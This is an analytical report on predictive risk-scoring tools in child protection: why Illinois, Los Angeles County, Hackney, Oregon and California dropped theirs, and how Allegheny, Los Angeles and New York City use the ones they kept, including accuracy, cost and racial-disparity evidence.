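Bad data may have caused some of the tool's errors in Illinois. According to the Associated Press (2017), the *Tribune* found many data entry errors in two of the cases that ended in death. The tool also failed to link many children's investigations to those of siblings or other adults in the home. Eckerd believed that accurate data would have changed the results. Even if Eckerd was right, Illinois could not rely on a tool that needed better records than the state had. A state with cleaner records might have had fewer problems.

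Walker also had reasons to end the contract that were unrelated to how well the tool predicted. According to a *Tribune* passage quoted in a reader's comment below Miller's post, two inspectors general reported in July 2017 that the agency and Walker's predecessor, George Sheldon, had mismanaged the contract by treating it as a grant, which avoided the state's bidding rules. Sheldon had already left by then.

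### Vendor trials in Los Angeles and Hackney

Project AURA, which the software company SAS built for Los Angeles County, was meant to identify children at risk of a tragic outcome. Michael Nash, a retired judge who headed the county's Office of Child Protection, reviewed it after an 11-year-old boy's death. Nash (2017) reports in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* that AURA correctly flagged 171 cases and wrongly flagged 3,829, so its precision was about 4 percent.

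Nash worried that so many false alarms would overwhelm the county, though some of the children he counted as "not at risk" may have been in danger.

AURA was better at ranking cases than its precision suggests. Fostering Reform (2016), a blog that favoured the tool, reports that the highest-scoring tenth of referrals included 76 percent of those followed by a serious event within six months. A referral in that group was thus 7.6 times as likely as the average referral to be followed by such an event, but precision could still be low because these events were rare. The county may have been right that it could not use the tool, even if the model was fairly good at identifying children at higher risk.

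Nash also criticised AURA as a "black box", because SAS did not disclose how the variables affected the score. He made the same complaint about Structured Decision Making, the manual risk assessment the county already used, but recommended keeping it. That tool had published validation studies and an established place in the county's work, and Nash saw no strong alternative.

Secrecy was also a problem in Hackney. The council would not say which data its Early Help Profiling System used because the vendor, Xantura, considered the information commercially sensitive. Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families* reported the refusal in October 2018, and Xantura dropped its objection that December. The council had also not told families that it was using their data because, it said, telling them could prejudice the process.

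Hackney Council said it ended the trial because the data were more limited than expected and of variable quality, and the insights were not useful enough to justify more spending (Hackney Citizen, *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge*). It did not cite secrecy or lack of consent. Payments to Xantura had reached £361,400 over four years, including £91,400 from a London innovation programme.

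The trial identified seven children the council did not already know about who would benefit from early help. A policy network had reported that 80 percent of the alerts from Xantura's system were valid. Both figures could be right if most of the alerts concerned families the council already knew, in which case the alerts would have been accurate but given social workers very little new information.

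CYP Now's *Early Help Profiling System* describes a potential saving of £1.3 million a year for each council. Hackney spent roughly £52,000 for each of the seven newly identified children, close to a Hackney official's figure for keeping one child in care for a year. The council would have recovered the money only if early help had kept most of those children out of care for about a year. No one acted on the alerts during the trial, so the council could not tell from it whether early help would have done so.

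### Racial equity in Oregon and California

Oregon based its screening tool on Allegheny's but used only its own child welfare data. The tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home or named in another report assigned for investigation within two years. Oregon's Department of Human Services described a statistical correction intended to address historical bias in the data.

On 19 May 2022 Oregon's Department of Human Services told staff that hotline workers would stop using the tool at the end of June, to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, report that a spokesman would not give further details or discuss the disparities behind the change. The tool had a built-in fairness correction, and the department gave no figures to show whether that correction had failed.

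The spokesman also said the tool would not work with the state's new screening process, which used Structured Decision Making. Officials expected the new process to produce more equitable decisions but gave no figures to support this either.

Outside pressure may have influenced the timing, though the department said it had long been considering a change. The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's scores. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had also asked the department about bias. A separate Oregon tool, meant to help decide when foster children could go home, had been on hold for months because its data were inadequate.

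California had also given up on a statewide model. It spent $195,273 on a two-year grant to develop the idea with Putnam-Hornstein's team, then stopped after examining the possible effects on racial equity. A spokesman told the Associated Press that "these findings resulted in the state ceasing exploration", but did not say what the findings were.

### Why a withdrawal is weak evidence of a bad model

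Only Illinois and Los Angeles County gave poor predictions as a main reason, and neither case shows how well the model ranked children compared with workers' unaided judgement. Hackney's reason was closer to a lack of useful information. Tolley objected to the test itself, and Oregon objected to disparities but did not describe them.

Legal doubts can stop a project before anyone has evidence about its accuracy. Researchers abandoned the Danish pilot, for example, because they doubted they could legally test it on real families. Cost is a weaker explanation, since Allegheny spent over a million dollars developing its tool, much more than Illinois or Hackney paid, and kept it. Hackney's problem was the lack of benefit for the money.

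When a vendor keeps its formula secret, it is harder to tell why an agency stopped using a tool. Outsiders cannot tell whether false alarms come from bad data, badly chosen variables or an event too rare to predict precisely. An agency that wants to end an embarrassing contract can also blame the model without anyone being able to check.

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, collected 61 examples of public bodies cancelling, pausing or banning automated systems. They recorded every reason they found for each, so one system could count under several reasons.

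| Reason | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |

Doubts about effectiveness rank first among the reasons for ending a system, but only five of the 61 systems were in child protection. More than half were in policing and law, where many of the cases were bans on facial recognition. The study also has no comparison group of systems that stayed in use, so it cannot show whether agencies are more likely to end ineffective tools than effective ones. Some ineffective tools may remain in use because no journalist or campaigner has looked at them.

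### The tools that agencies kept

An agency can keep a tool that does not do its intended job. In Los Angeles County, several caseworkers told Nash that they mostly used Structured Decision Making to document decisions they had already made, and some filled it in only because they "have to". Agencies may therefore keep a tool because of a rule, a contract or the lack of an alternative.

Three predictive systems in use in 2026 affect different decisions.

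| Place | What the score affects | Officials' defence |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Whether to investigate reports, mostly of neglect | Workers otherwise have to decide with very imperfect information |
| Los Angeles County | Supervision of high-risk investigations, and whether to reconsider some low-risk ones | The score helps offices address dangers early and direct resources |
| New York City | Which cases staff review | Staff make the final decisions |

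Allegheny's tool has had by far the most published testing, including checks of its accuracy on old records, the ACLU's audit and several studies of its effects. The county has kept using it despite the Justice Department's reported scrutiny. It also kept using it even though the developers had found no statistically significant effect on the racial gap in investigations, in an unpublished analysis that the county gave the Associated Press in 2022. The 2026 study that two of the developers co-wrote does report a narrower gap.

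Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, opposes giving parents their scores because she worries it would discourage people from seeking services. But in 2022, Douglas County said it would share scores with families who asked, and a manager in Larimer County, Colorado, called it "unethical" not to share them.

#### Los Angeles County's new model

After AURA, Los Angeles County turned to another predictive model, which it has used since August 2021. The model, built from 292 variables in the county's own child protection records, scores referrals from 1 to 10 after the hotline has decided to investigate. Participating offices supervise an investigation more closely if the referral scores 10 and includes a child aged 10 or under.

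*Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.83, which it wrongly describes as the share of test cases classified correctly. Among children with risk scores in the top tenth, 57 percent entered foster care within two years. AURA's much lower precision can't fairly be compared with this figure, because AURA predicted a far rarer event.

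The developers also report that deaths and near-deaths after high-risk investigations were 23 percent lower in the first three offices to use the model than in other offices. The July 2026 report does not include the number of deaths or a margin of error, and it does not indicate that the county chose the offices at random. Families in the first three offices also received more staff contact, so the difference may be due to that contact rather than the accuracy of the score.

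The county has since added its other offices, and the last is due to start in late summer 2026. Once they are all using the model, offices for a new comparison will be harder to find.

In July 2025, three offices began using low scores to identify investigations they might close early. An investigation qualifies if its referral scores in the bottom half and meets other conditions, such as having no current allegation of physical or sexual abuse. Staff then review the file and decide whether to close the investigation early. In the first five months, 378 of 2,005 investigations qualified.

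The human review matters because staff in all three offices said the model sometimes flagged neglect reports that clearly needed an investigation, usually because the family had little history on file. The county planned to start tracking decisions and later referrals in May 2026, ten months after the launch, so the July report has no results on whether families were safe after staff closed their investigations.

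Racial disparity also remains a concern in Los Angeles. In the first few months of the pilot, Black children were the subject of nearly half of the investigations flagged for closer supervision in the city of Lancaster, where 22 percent of children are Black. The county also used the model to look for unnecessary investigations of Black children, reviewing 40 low-scoring referrals that had led to an investigation but no substantiated finding. Reviewers thought the hotline had been right to send them for investigation despite the low scores, because many of the families needed follow-up and services.

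#### New York City's six algorithms

Since 2018, New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a model to identify children at high risk of severe harm. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a highly critical article, reports that the agency now has six algorithms. The original model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Severe harm is a closer measure of maltreatment than removal is, but the cases were more than a decade old by 2026.

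The variables include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and whether a parent suffered abuse as a child. Past contact with the agency counts even if investigators found no maltreatment. Critics object that using these variables penalises families for poverty and for things parents cannot change. The variables may still help to predict harm. The city does not explain in detail in its yearly disclosures what data the algorithms were trained on or how caseworkers use them.

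The agency's own technical audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups". The agency attributes this partly to real differences between groups and partly to implicit and systemic bias. It sees no need for public oversight because the algorithms only rank cases for staff to review. But the ranking determines which families get a second look, so a child ranked too low may not get one.
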